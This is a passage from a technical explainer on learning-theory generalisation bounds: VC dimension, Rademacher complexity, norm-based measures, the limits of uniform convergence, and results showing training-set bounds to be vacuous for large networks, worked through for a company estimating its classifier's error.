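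The weights need not express anyone's beliefs. Badly chosen weights make the bound large, but it still holds as long as the weights were chosen before seeing the data. A forecaster who waited for the data and then gave the winning rule a weight of 1 would be applying the test-set formula to training errors, and the bound would no longer be valid.

One way to fix the weights P(h) is to choose a binary code for models in which no codeword is the beginning of another, and set P(h) = 2^(−length of h in bits). Each bit then adds ln 2, about 0.69, to the complexity term. With a million examples, the bound on the gap is 1.9 percentage points for a model that takes 1,000 bits. It is 167 points for the 8-bit network because, in the code used for that calculation, every model takes 8 million bits, even those that a better code could describe in fewer. Methods that compress trained networks try to find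 these shorter descriptions.

The proof never uses simplicity, although the bound's name suggests that simple models are more likely to be right. The bound is just as valid if the code gives its shortest codeword to the most complicated model in the class. Sutherland makes a similar point about measures of whole classes, which limit how varied a set of models is without defining what makes a model simple.

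### Infinite classes and the VC dimension

Discretising depends on how a particular machine stores numbers, and it ignores the fact that many different parameter settings give the same predictions. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided both problems in work published around 1970. Even an infinite class can produce only a finite number of labellings on any m inputs. The *growth function* Π(m) is the largest number of labellings the class can produce on m inputs. For example, there are infinitely many rules of the form "flag if the brightness exceeds θ", but on m images of different brightness they produce only m + 1 labellings.

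A class *shatters* a set of inputs if it can produce every possible labelling of them, and its *VC dimension* d is the size of the largest set it can shatter. Straight lines in the plane can shatter three points that are not in a row, but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3. Linear classifiers on k input numbers have VC dimension k + 1, which equals their number of parameters. The two numbers can differ for other classes. For example, the rules "flag if sin(tx) is positive" have a single parameter t and an infinite VC dimension.

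Up to d inputs, the growth function can be as large as 2^m. Beyond that it slows to a polynomial:

Π(m) ≤ (em/d)^d, for m ≥ d.

Linear classifiers with 100 inputs can label 200,000 points in at most about e^868 ways, out of 2^200,000 (about e^138,629) possible labellings.

The union bound cannot yet run over labellings instead of models, because the true error depends on all possible inputs, not just those in the sample. The proof removes the true error in four steps.

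1. Imagine a second sample of m examples from D, the "ghost sample". If some model's true error differs from its training error by t, then its error on the ghost sample will probably differ from its training error by at least t/2. The probability of a gap of t is therefore at most twice the probability of a difference of t/2 between the two samples (provided mt² is at least 2).
2. Only the 2m examples now matter, and on these the class produces at most Π(2m) labellings.
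3. Consider one labelling. The two samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th training example with the i-th ghost example, according to a coin toss for each i, does not change any probability. After the swaps, the difference between the two error rates is an average of m random quantities between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that it reaches t/2 in either direction to 2e^(−mt²/8).
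4. The union bound over labellings gives a total of 4·Π(2m)·e^(−mt²/8).

Setting the total equal to δ, and using the polynomial limit on Π, gives a gap of at most

√( (8/m) · ( d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ) ) ).

Suppose the company trains a linear classifier on 100 numerical features of each image, using 100,000 images. Then d = 101, and at δ = 0.05:

- 2em/d ≈ 5,383, and its logarithm is 8.59
- d ln(2em/d) ≈ 867.7, and ln(4/δ) ≈ 4.4
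- gap = √( 8 × 872.1 / 100,000 ) ≈ 0.26

If the classifier got 2% of its training images wrong, its true error would be at most 28%. This bound is not vacuous, but it is far above the 3% true error of a program that clears every image. Reducing the gap between the training error and the bound to 5 percentage points would take about 4 million images.

### Where the slack comes from

Some of the 0.26 comes from the constants in the proof. If the company instead stores its 101 parameters as 64-bit numbers and applies the finite formula, the gap is 0.15, even though 2^6,464 is far larger than e^868. The factor of 8 in the VC formula more than cancels the gain from counting labellings. Vapnik's more careful classical version of the proof has 1 in place of 8, which reduces the gap to 0.093.

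*Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand, 2021) shows how much the constants matter by comparing upper limits on the error of a model that comes from a class of VC dimension 50 and makes no errors on 2,000 training examples. Two of Vapnik's bounds give 55% and 37%, and one by Catoni gives 30%. The paper's own bound gives 16.5%, because it replaces Hoeffding's inequality with an exact calculation and uses a larger ghost sample, which requires no extra data because the sample is imaginary. The formula with the factor of 8 gives 105% for the same case. The paper also examines a bound without the logarithm, which is tighter in the limit of infinite data but becomes tighter than Vapnik's only at about 10^335 examples per unit of VC dimension. Held-out data would give a far lower limit than any of these bounds, since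 2,000 test examples with no errors put the true error below 0.15%.

The union bound also adds slack. Kakade, in *Empirical Process Theory and Oracle Inequalities*, notes that it is fairly tight for independent events and loose for correlated ones. Two networks that differ in the last bit of one weight make almost the same predictions, so a sample that gives a misleading error estimate for one will do the same for the other, but the finite formula counts the two failures separately. Counting labellings removes exact duplicates but leaves near-duplicates. No general improvement is possible, however, because Langford constructs a problem in which each classifier uses its own feature, the features are independent given the label, and the Occam's razor bound fails with probability at least δ − δ², which is 4.75% at δ = 0.05. A tighter bound therefore needs extra information, such as how much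 the models' predictions overlap.

The bound must also hold for every model in the class. Large networks can fit random labels, so somebody could train one on the company's images together with a much larger set of deliberately mislabelled ones. That network would have almost no training error on the company's images but a very high true error. It belongs to the same class as the model the company trained, so a bound on the largest gap between training error and true error in the class has to allow for it. Better constants cannot help, because the largest gap is itself very large.

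The bound also has to hold for every distribution, which is why the growth function uses the worst possible placement of the inputs. *On the VC-dimension of neural networks with binary weights* studies a one-layer network whose weights and inputs are all +1 or −1. Even for this simple network, unusual sets of inputs determine the VC dimension, and the corresponding figure for typical sets is smaller. In the lecture slides *Fondements théoriques du deep learning*, Gerchinovitz, Malgouyres and colleagues say that VC bounds exceed 1 in many practical uses of deep learning because they must hold for both all distributions and all predictors.

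### Why the worst case is real

The *no-free-lunch theorem* shows that no proof can give small bounds for large networks without further assumptions. In Sutherland's version, the class has a VC dimension of at least 2m and the learner gets m examples. For every learning algorithm, there is a distribution on which some model in the class makes no errors, but the algorithm returns a model with a true error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

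The proof takes 2m points that the class shatters, makes them equally likely, and labels each by a coin toss. Whatever the labels, some model in the class fits them perfectly. The training sample contains at most half of the points, and their labels carry no information about the others. The algorithm therefore gets each unseen point wrong with probability 1/2, so its expected error is at least 1/4. This is an average over all labellings, so at least one labelling has an expected error of at least 1/4. Because an error rate cannot exceed 1, the error on that labelling exceeds 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

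The theorem applies to networks of ordinary size. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows how to build ReLU networks with a very large VC dimension. Each unit in a ReLU network outputs its input or zero, whichever is larger. One such network, with 53 layers and a million parameters, can shatter almost 10 million points. So for any method of training that network on up to almost 5 million examples, there is a distribution on which it does badly.

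Sutherland also gives a milder lower bound for training sets larger than half the VC dimension. For any algorithm, there is some distribution on which, with probability at least 1/64, the model it returns has an error at least √(d/(320m)) above that of the best model in the class. For the company's linear classifier this is 0.18 percentage points, whereas the VC formula guarantees only that the model with the fewest training errors is within 53 points of the best. Both bounds on the excess error shrink roughly like √(d/m), but they differ in a logarithm and the constants.

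The labels in the proof's hard distribution are unrelated to each other, so no example helps to predict another, and the distribution depends on both the algorithm and the sample size. By contrast, two of the company's photographs that look alike usually deserve the same answer, and nobody picked the images to defeat the training method. Sutherland adds that experience shows some kinds of classes work better than others, which could not happen if every labelling of the world were equally likely.

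People sometimes draw sweeping conclusions from results of this type. For example, a 2024 paper by van Rooij and others argues from a proof of computational hardness that AI systems with human-like minds are out of reach for the foreseeable future. Sutherland reads the proof as showing that any efficient learning algorithm fails on some distributions, without showing whether human behaviour is one of them.

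The theorem means that a useful training-set bound must use information about the particular data, the particular model or the training method. Many quantities could supply this information, but most are hard to obtain.

### Which quantities the company could compute

| Quantity | What must be known | Computable from the training sample? | Usual substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight P(h) | A weighting or code fixed before training | Yes, once training has chosen h | None needed |
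| VC dimension | The largest set of inputs the architecture can shatter | No, it does not depend on the sample | An upper bound from the numbers of weights, layers and units |
| Rademacher complexity | How well the best model in the class can fit random labels on the training inputs | In principle; for a large network, not in practice | A formula in the sizes of the weight matrices |
| Lipschitz constant | The largest ratio of output change to input change, over all inputs | No, it depends on the weights and is too hard to calculate exactly | The product of the layers' separate constants |
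| Stability constant | The largest change in any loss when one example leaves the training set, over all training sets | No | A theorem about the algorithm, or a few retrainings |
| Mutual information between data and weights | How trained weights vary with the training set, over all possible training sets | No, one sample gives one set of weights | The size of the weights in bits, or an experiment with extra labelled data |
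| Properties of D | For example, how noisy the labels are | No | An assumption, or the worst case |

The **VC dimension** is hard to calculate exactly, even for a finite class given as an explicit list of sets. Foucaud, Mc Inerney and colleagues (2025) show in *The Parameterized Complexity of Computing the VC-Dimension* that, under a standard conjecture about computation, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of points, so trying every subset is close to the best one can do. Earlier work that they cite rules out good approximations in reasonable time, under a related conjecture.

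Upper limits on the VC dimension are much easier to calculate. The formula of Bartlett and colleagues needs only the layout of the network. For a ReLU network with a million weights spread evenly over ten layers of 316 units, it gives a VC dimension of at most about 119 million. The VC bound is vacuous with a million training examples, and guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.05 would take nearly 5 trillion. The limits are higher for networks with smooth activation functions. *PhysicsGP*, a paper on selecting events in particle physics, quotes limits between the square and the fourth power of the number of parameters. For a network with 1,000 parameters, the fourth power allows a VC dimension of 10^12, and the paper concludes that a reasonable bound would need more than 10^13 examples, against a typical training set of 10^5.

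*Bound to Disagree* (Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain, 2026) classes VC bounds for deep networks as vacuous and not computable. That is fair for bounds that use the exact VC dimension. The company could easily compute a bound from an upper limit on the dimension, but it would be useless. It would also be the same for every network with that layout, trained or untrained, because the VC dimension is a property of the whole class of networks.

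**Rademacher complexity.** This replaces the worst placement of inputs with the inputs the company actually has. Let σ₁, …, σ_m be coin tosses worth +1 or −1, and let the models output +1 or −1. The complexity is the average, over the coin tosses, of the best agreement that any model in the class can reach with them:

R = E[ max over h of (1/m) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is at most R + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2m)) for every model in the class. Evaluating this bound needs no knowledge of D beyond the training sample, but computing R requires finding the best possible fit to random labels. Training the network on random labels gives only a lower estimate of R, since other weights might fit better, and a valid bound requires an upper one. If the network can fit any labels on its training images, R must be 1 and the bound is vacuous.

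Theorists therefore derive upper bounds on R from the weight matrices. Gerchinovitz and colleagues quote one that is roughly B√L·M₁M₂⋯M_L/√m for a network with L layers, where B limits the length of the input vectors and M_j limits the Frobenius norm of layer j (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). With ten layers, a norm of 2 in each, B = 1 and a million examples, the bound is about 3.2 on the scale of the network's raw outputs. Real layers often have much larger norms. Even a 316-by-316 identity matrix has a norm of 17.8, and ten of those multiply to about 3 trillion. B also has to hold for every input that D can produce, which is easy to ensure for pixel values and harder for data without natural limits. Some other norm bounds contain constants that nobody has worked out. Bazinet and colleagues say that norm-based bounds are generally vacuous and sometimes even get larger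 as networks generalise better.

A Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change. If it is 5, moving the input by a distance of 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.5. Calculating it exactly is NP-hard even for ReLU networks with two layers. The usual substitute multiplies the constants of the layers, so ten layers that can each double a distance get a constant of 1,024, even if no input is stretched that much by every layer. Measuring the steepest change around the training images gives a smaller number, but it is only a lower bound because the network could be steeper elsewhere.

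**Stability constants.** An algorithm is stable if leaving out one training example hardly changes the result. Let β be the largest change this can cause in the loss on any example, for any training set. For a loss between 0 and 1, the classical bound on the gap is

2β + (4mβ + 1) · √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) ).

With 10,000 examples, β = 0.0001 gives a gap of 0.06 and β = 0.001 gives 0.50, so the company would have to know β very precisely. For some methods, such as support vector machines with a fixed penalty on large weights, a theorem gives β. Retraining a large network without a few of its images would not establish β, because it shows only the effect of those removals from one training set, and β is the maximum over every removal from every training set. If the loss counts errors and the algorithm has no randomness, β equals 1 whenever removing one example can change even one prediction, so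 stability bounds generally use a smoother loss than the error rate.

**Mutual information** measures, in nats (natural-log units), how much the trained weights reveal about the training set. If it is I, the gap averaged over all training sets is at most √(I/(2m)). This is a weaker guarantee than the others because it does not limit the gap for the one model that the company has. Calculating I would require knowing how the weights vary over training sets that the company never drew. However, I is at most the information that the weights can hold, which is 5.5 million nats for a million 8-bit parameters. Using that maximum gives a bound of 1.67, the same as the union bound.

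A newer version avoids this with an experiment. The company would collect twice as many labelled examples as it needs, toss coins to decide which half to train on, and measure how much the trained model reveals about the tosses. Bazinet and colleagues point out that the resulting guarantee either holds only on average or limits the error on the unused half rather than the true error. The company could measure the error on the unused half directly.

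Some bounds shrink like 1/m instead of 1/√m if D is well behaved, for example if few inputs have nearly equal chances of either label. Leboeuf and colleagues object that such conditions are hard to verify. One could also replace the growth function with the average number of labellings on samples from D, which is never larger, but that average also depends on D. So does any measure of how far the images in use differ from those in training. A company that relies on such a bound has to assume the condition or check it, and checking takes more labelled examples from D, which it could use as a test set instead.

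## Complexity measures for trained networks and the limits proved for them

No bound can be small for every class, distribution and training method, so theorists have looked for quantities that are small for the networks people train in practice. They have proposed dozens of these *complexity measures* or *generalisation measures*, most of them calculated from the trained weights. Experiments with thousands of networks show that many of them track the true error poorly, and several theorems show that none can track it closely in every case.

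### Networks that fit random labels

Much of this work responds to an experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016). The researchers replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one, then trained ordinary image networks on it without changing any settings. A small Inception network with 1.65 million parameters classified all its training images correctly whether the labels were true or random. On test images it was right 85.75% of the time after training on true labels and 9.78% after training on random ones, which is about chance level for ten classes. The networks also fitted images made of pure noise. On ImageNet, which has about a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger network learned 95.2% of the random labels.

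The size of the class alone cannot explain why the network generalises. On images with random labels, the gap between training error and true error is about 90 points. A bound that depends only on the class and the number of examples must hold for every distribution, including this one, so it must allow a gap of 90 points. It then allows the same gap for the network trained on true labels, whose gap was about 14 points.

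Even if training reaches only part of the class that the architecture defines, that part includes more than simple models. Otherwise, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out, random labels would have led to a high training error, and they did not. Most of the networks still fitted the random labels with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) switched on. Weight decay is a *regulariser*, an addition to training that discourages complicated solutions. When Zhang and colleagues switched off both weight decay and random cropping of the images, the Inception network's test accuracy fell only from 89.05% to 85.75%.

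Uniform stability, the largest change in the loss that one training example can cause, fails for a similar reason. It depends on the algorithm and not on the labels, so it has the same value for true and random labels. Smaller networks can fit random labels too. Zhang and colleagues prove that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labels on n inputs of d numbers each. For CIFAR-10, that is about 103,000 parameters, a sixteenth as many as the Inception network has.

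A complexity measure must take different values for a network that learned true labels and one that memorised random labels if it is to explain why only the first generalises. The two networks have the same architecture and training method but different weights, so theorists looked for measures that depend on the weights.

### Norms and margins

A classifier with several classes calculates a score for each class and picks the highest. Its *margin* on an example is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the others, so the margin is positive when the answer is right. The *spectral norm* of a weight matrix, written ‖W‖₂, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. Bounds that combine the two have roughly this form, leaving out logarithms:

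err_D(f) ≤ (share of training examples with margin at most γ) + c · (B · L · √width) / (γ√m) · ‖W₁‖₂⋯‖W_L‖₂ · dist.

Here L is the number of layers, B is an upper limit on the length of the inputs, c is a constant, and dist measures how far the weights have moved from their random starting values, relative to their spectral norms. A larger γ shrinks the second term but makes more training examples count as errors.

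A network with large margins and small norms makes the same predictions when its weights change slightly, so the bound can count many nearby weight settings as one. Multiplying the last layer by ten changes no predictions, and the bound also stays the same because the margins and the norm both grow tenfold.

In *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020) use the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest possible margin, to show what such bounds can achieve. The VC bound for this classifier gets worse as the number of input features grows. A margin bound doesn't depend on the number of features, so it can explain why the classifier still does well with far more features than examples. But the norm of the trained weights is small only because the data are easy to separate, and rescaling the weights after training would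 change the norm without changing the true error. So a norm may correlate with the true error in some experiments and not in others.

### Ranking thousands of networks

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) tested more than 40 complexity measures in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*. They varied seven training choices, including depth, width, batch size and learning rate, with three options for each, which gave 3⁷ = 2,187 networks for CIFAR-10. Repeated runs and a second dataset brought the total to more than 10,000. They trained every network to about the same low training loss and recorded the gap between its training and test error.

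Nearly all the bounds were vacuous, so the study tested only whether each measure ranks the networks correctly. Kendall's τ is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks correctly, −1 if it ranks every pair incorrectly, and 0 if it does no better than chance. The right-hand column converts τ into the share of pairs ranked correctly, with ties counting as half.

| Measure | τ | Pairs in the right order |
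|---|---|---|
| Spectral-norm margin bound | −0.54 | 23% |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | −0.26 | 37% |
| Upper limit on the VC dimension | −0.25 | 37% |
| Number of parameters | −0.18 | 41% |
| Path norm (a norm that sums over paths through the network) | 0.37 | 69% |
| Sharpness, scaled to the size of each weight | 0.48 | 74% |
| The true gap plus random noise of 2 points | 0.71 | 86% |

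The spectral-norm bound tended to rank networks in the wrong order, increasing with depth while the actual gap between training and test error shrank. The most successful measure was *sharpness*, which is how much perturbing the weights raises the training error.

A measure may have a fairly high τ even if it captures only one training choice. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a measure that captured network depth perfectly and was random in every other respect would have a τ of 0.36, almost the same as the path norm's. They therefore also averaged τ over groups of networks that differ in a single training choice. On this average, the depth-only measure scores 0.11 and the path norm 0.31.

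Dziugaite and colleagues object to averaging altogether, because a theory that works on average may still fail completely under some conditions. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers, varying learning rate, depth, width and the number of training examples. For each comparison, they trained ten networks at each of two settings that differed in one respect, then checked whether the measure predicted which setting had the larger generalisation gap. They discarded comparisons in which the difference was within the noise. Across 24 measures and about 1.6 million rankings, every measure had at least one comparison in which it was wrong every time.

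The worst case is a harsh standard because one unusual pair of settings is enough to fail it, so the breakdown by training choice is more informative. Most measures correctly predicted the effect of adding training data, and norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed. Many measures failed in most comparisons of depth, although a few based on PAC-Bayes bounds partly succeeded. The evidence on width is thin because only 328 of 4,000 comparisons passed the noise filter. The two studies also disagree about depth on CIFAR-10, where Jiang and colleagues found measures that worked well and Dziugaite and colleagues found none that did much better than chance on average. One possible reason is that most networks in the earlier study used dropout, a regulariser that switches off units at random, and those in the later study did not.

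Neither study gives the error rate of the company's classifier. A measure could rank all 2,187 networks perfectly and still give a bound a thousand times too large. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that error on held-out data gives a precise number for one model but doesn't explain why the model works or what would happen if someone doubled its depth. Theorists keep looking for measures partly because they want that explanation, but the company doesn't need it to state an error rate.

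### More data, larger bounds

A training-set bound should at least shrink as the training set grows. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that the leading norm bounds could grow instead. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, varying the number of training examples. They trained on one example at a time and stopped once 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10.

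As the number of training examples m increased, test error fell in proportion to m^−0.43, while the bounds grew at least as fast as m^0.68. Ten times the data therefore cut the error rate by a factor of about 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least about 4.8. The bounds have √m in the denominator, but the product of the spectral norms in the numerator grew in proportion to m, which more than cancelled it. The distance from the starting weights also grew, at least as fast as m^0.4.

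Measuring distance from a better reference point would not obviously help. When Nagarajan and Kolter trained two networks from the same starting weights on separate samples, the networks ended up further apart as the samples grew. An older bound that counts parameters is far too large, but it does shrink like 1/√m, where m is the sample size. Replacing the parameter count with norms therefore made the bounds scale worse with sample size.

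The result depends on the setting, and the bounds were better when each training step used a larger batch of examples. Nagarajan and Kolter still suspected that the problem came from the proof method all these bounds share.

### Where uniform convergence provably fails

Uniform convergence limits the difference between training error and true error for every model in a class at once. After the random-label experiment, the obvious fix was to shrink the class to the models that training really produces from the data at hand. Nagarajan and Kolter defined the tightest bound this approach allows. Their definition excludes a collection of training sets whose total probability is at most δ and keeps only the models that the algorithm learns from the remaining sets. It then takes the largest difference between true error and training error over all pairings of a kept model with a kept training set,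 including sets from which the model did not learn. The tightest bound is the smallest value this largest difference can take over all choices of the excluded collection.

The first example is a linear classifier trained on m examples. Each input has two parts, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first part is a signal, 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√m. The second part is D random numbers, drawn independently of the label from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 32/D. The weights start at zero, and one training step gives w₁ = 2mu for the signal and w₂ = Σ yᵢx₂ᵢ for the noise, which is the sum of the training set's noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

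Suppose that m is 1,000 and D is 1,024,000. The classifier's output, multiplied by the correct label so that a positive number means a right answer, then works out as follows:

- On a fresh example the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 32√(m/D) = 1. The answer is wrong only if the noise falls below −4, which happens about 3 times in 100,000.
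- On a training example the signal again contributes 4. The sum w₂ contains that example's own noise vector, which contributes about 32 more, so the output is about 36.
- On a training example with the sign of its noise reversed, the output is about 4 − 32 = −28, so the answer is wrong.

Reversing the noise in every example of a training sample S gives another sample, S′, which is as likely as S because the normal distribution is symmetric. Setting aside a quarter of all samples breaks up at most half of these pairs, so at least one pair remains intact. The model learned from S has a true error of about 0.003% but gets every example in S′ wrong. The tightest uniform bound on the gap is therefore about 99.997%, even though nearly every model the algorithm learns is almost perfect.

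Norm bounds fail here as well. For a linear classifier, the usual quantity is the length of the input times the length of the weight vector, divided by the product of the margin and √m. In this example it is about 0.94 for every m.

That classifier is artificial, so Nagarajan and Kolter looked for the same effect in a neural network trained in the ordinary way. They drew points at random from two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, one of radius 1 and one of radius 1.1, and trained a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units to tell which sphere a point is on. Between about 4,000 and 65,000 training examples, the test error fell roughly like 1/√m. To construct S′, they moved each training point along its radius to the other sphere and changed its label to match. This sample too is as likely as the original, because the points are spread evenly over both spheres. The network misclassified every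 point in S′, even when S′ had about 60,000 points.

Pictures of the decision boundary suggest why. Around random new points, the boundary mostly runs between the spheres, as it should, but near each training point it bulges far enough to misclassify the matching point on the other sphere. Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks in general learn a boundary that is simple overall but has many small irregularities near the training data, which hardly affect the true error but make uniform bounds very large. The sphere experiment supports this for one task and one way of training. The argument does not exclude useful uniform bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

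The linear example also relies on a harmless difference, in which the model's true error is low and its error on S′ is high. A company cares only about the reverse case, where the true error exceeds the measured one, and the theorem doesn't apply to a bound that limits only that excess. Nagarajan and Kolter accept this, but they show that even PAC-Bayes bounds, which theorists usually state in one direction, can be no smaller than the two-sided quantity.

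*On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning*, by Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, studies a related problem, linear regression on noisy data. Two-sided uniform convergence also cannot explain why the solution with the smallest norm approaches the best possible error as the data grow, but a weaker form that covers only predictors that fit the training data exactly can explain it.

### Estimating error from the training set alone

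Both of these results concern one method of proof. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2024), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, asked whether any formula at all could do the job. They call a class H *estimable* with accuracy ε from n examples if there is a function E such that, for every learning algorithm A and every distribution D on which some model in H makes no errors,

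| E(A(S), S) − err_D(A(S)) | < ε

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample S. The function E may be any calculation on the learned model and the training set. If such an E exists, E + ε is an upper bound that exceeds the true error by less than 2ε. If a tight bound exists, it can serve as E. So the class is estimable exactly when some bound is tight for all those algorithms and distributions.

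The theorem concerns a class with a large VC dimension d. With n ≤ d/2 training examples, no E is accurate to within (d − n)/(4d), which is at least 1/8. The proof takes d inputs that the class can label in every way and compares two situations:

1. The algorithm ignores the data and always returns one fixed model h, and h happens to be the rule that produced the labels. Its true error is 0.
2. The labels come from coin tosses, and the algorithm returns a model h chosen at random from those that fit the training sample. As in the proof of the no-free-lunch theorem, its true error is at least about 1/4.

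If the true rule in the first situation is also random, the pair (h, S) has the same probability distribution in both situations. E depends only on this pair, so its answer also has the same distribution in both. No number is less than 1/8 away from both 0 and 1/4, so E must fail at least about half the time in one of the two situations.

This theorem applies to the million-parameter network with 53 layers, which can shatter almost 10 million points, for any training set of up to almost 5 million examples. For a class like that, no function of the weights and the training data can reliably estimate the error to within 12.5 percentage points across all these cases. The company's 10,000 test images give its classifier's error to within about a quarter of a point, because they distinguish the two situations directly.

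The first situation relies on an unusual algorithm that ignores its data. Someone who knew that the algorithm always returns h could estimate the error by using the training examples as a test set. Gastpar and colleagues therefore also consider estimators that get a full description of the algorithm, and prove a trade-off for them. If no algorithm can learn all of H from n examples, an algorithm that learns a suitable part of H well cannot have a tight bound across the whole of H.

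Parity functions illustrate this. A parity function looks at a fixed subset of the input bits and outputs whether the number of ones among them is odd. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose an algorithm prefers certain parities and returns one of them whenever one fits the data. The returned parity is either the true rule, with a true error of 0, or a coincidental fit, with a true error of 1/2. With fewer examples than input bits, it may be impossible to tell which. Gastpar and colleagues show that every estimator is then off by at least 1/4 in at least 14% of cases. In a version with 11 labels, the estimator is off by about 0.45 in at least 40% of cases, which is little better than choosing between the two possible errors by coin toss. The example is relevant to at least some neural networks, because they can learn parities of a suitable kind.

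### Algorithms that do have tight bounds

The same group later studied which algorithms escape the trade-off (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*). They call an algorithm *F-interpolating*, for a set F of favoured functions, if it returns a function from F whenever one fits the sample. Suppose F contains roughly 2^m functions, where m is the number of training examples, and any two of them agree on about half of the inputs. A wrong function in F fits the sample by luck with probability about 2^−m, so on average about one wrong function fits along with the right one. Whichever the algorithm returns, its true error is either 0 or about 1/2. Every estimate of that error is then off by nearly 1/4 or more with probability at least 0.16.

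Another of their lower bounds shows that any class of large VC dimension d contains such a set F, provided that m is at most √d/10. This is much more restrictive than the 2024 theorem's limit of d/2. For the network that shatters almost 10 million points, the bound covers training sets of only up to about 300 examples. The case of m between √d and d is open.

An algorithm has a tight bound if removing several training examples hardly changes its true error. To see why this kind of stability should be enough, suppose the company sets aside 10,000 of its 100,000 training images, trains on the other 90,000, and counts errors on the 10,000. If the algorithm is stable, a model trained on all 100,000 images has about the same true error as the model just tested. This condition is much weaker than uniform stability, but the company would have to know that its algorithm is stable on its own images,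 and the training set alone does not prove that.

Gastpar and colleagues also relate the existence of tight bounds to the variance of the algorithm's true error given the sample. Several distributions could have produced the same sample, and a tight bound exists if the learned model has about the same error under all of them. In the parity example, the error is 0 under some of these distributions and 1/2 under others, and no calculation on the sample can determine which error applies.

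### What the theorems assume

It is tempting to conclude that training-set bounds for large networks are hopeless. That conclusion needs more than the theorems provide.

The theorems require accuracy across a whole family of distributions, and they count every labelling in the family equally. With d inputs there are 2^d ways to assign two labels, and nearly all of them look random. Of the labellings of 10 million inputs, at most one in 2^9,000,000 has a description shorter than a million bits. A bound can therefore be loose for half of all labellings and still be tight for every labelling that occurs in practice. Gastpar and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their 2024 theorem does not show any particular bound to be loose for a particular algorithm and dataset, but they argue that theorists should then say which distributions or algorithms their bound is meant for.

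An estimator in the sense of the theorem must be close to the true error in both directions, whereas an upper bound can be far too high and still be correct. In the two situations of the 2024 proof, a valid bound must be large both times, which is too high in the first and appropriate in the second. It could still be small for an unusual kind of model, as long as such models rarely fit a sample by luck. When a valid bound is small, the company can rely on it at the stated confidence level without knowing whether its images belong to a favourable family, but the theorems limit how often this can happen.

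The remaining assumption is that there are too few examples for any algorithm to learn the whole class. This clearly holds for image networks that can memorise random labels, but less clearly for language models, many of which train on more words than they have parameters.

### Soft preferences for simple models

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the random-label experiment did not require new theory. The Occam's razor bound already accounts for the result, because its complexity term depends on the weight P(h) of the learned model instead of the size of the class.

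Wilson bases his intuition on a *soft inductive bias*, a preference for some solutions that does not rule out the others. One example is a polynomial with 150 terms and a penalty that rises steeply with the power of x, so that the fit uses high powers only when the data require them. It gives a reasonable curve for simple data and can also pass through every point of pure noise. Judging by its number of parameters or its ability to fit noise, one would expect it to overfit everything. Wilson also reproduced the experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, a much older statistical method. It fitted all the noisy labels, and its test error rose gradually with the noise, as it does for neural networks.

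Unlike a bound based on class size, the Occam's razor bound can differ between true and random labels for the same model class, as a calculation for CIFAR-10 shows. Fifty thousand random labels from ten classes contain about 166,000 bits of information. No code fixed in advance can describe models that fit most such labellings in fewer bits, so the complexity term is at least √(166,000 × 0.693/100,000), or about 1.07. The bound is therefore vacuous, as it should be for random labels. If a model described in 2,000 bits fits the true training labels without error, the bound on its true error is about 12%.

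The bound then depends on how briefly a trained network can be described. It beats random guessing only if a model that fits CIFAR-10 perfectly can be described in about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. The Inception network takes about 53 million bits at the usual 32 bits per parameter, so it would have to be compressed by a factor of 450. Wilson cites evidence that networks compress well and that larger ones often compress better after training, which would explain why some recent bounds get tighter as networks grow. For example, he gives an upper limit of 16.6% on the error of a CIFAR-10 model with millions of parameters.

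Wilson's argument is compatible with the theorems of Gastpar and colleagues. A code that gives short descriptions to some models must give long ones to nearly all the others, so the bound is loose for accurate models with long descriptions. Wilson in effect assumes that real data and training methods favour models with short descriptions.

Nagarajan and Kolter's result does not rule out every useful bound based on uniform convergence, though many people have read it that way. The Occam's razor bound is a form of uniform convergence, since it holds for all models at once, with a different margin for each. Nagarajan and Kolter show that their result covers bounds of this type, so no choice of weights P(h) can give a useful bound for their linear classifier as trained. But deleting its million noise weights leaves a classifier that has only a few parameters, makes no errors at all on this problem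 and has a small bound.

Nagarajan and Kolter suspect that earlier bounds for compressed or randomised networks succeeded because those changes removed irregularities left by training. If so, uniform convergence can still bound the error of a simplified network, but the company would have to deploy that network for the bound to apply to its product.

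## PAC-Bayes and compression bounds compared with held-out data

Most of the useful training-set bounds for large networks apply to a compressed or randomised version of the network. These bounds come from PAC-Bayes theory, in which the complexity term measures how far training has moved the model from a starting point fixed in advance.

### The PAC-Bayes bound term by term

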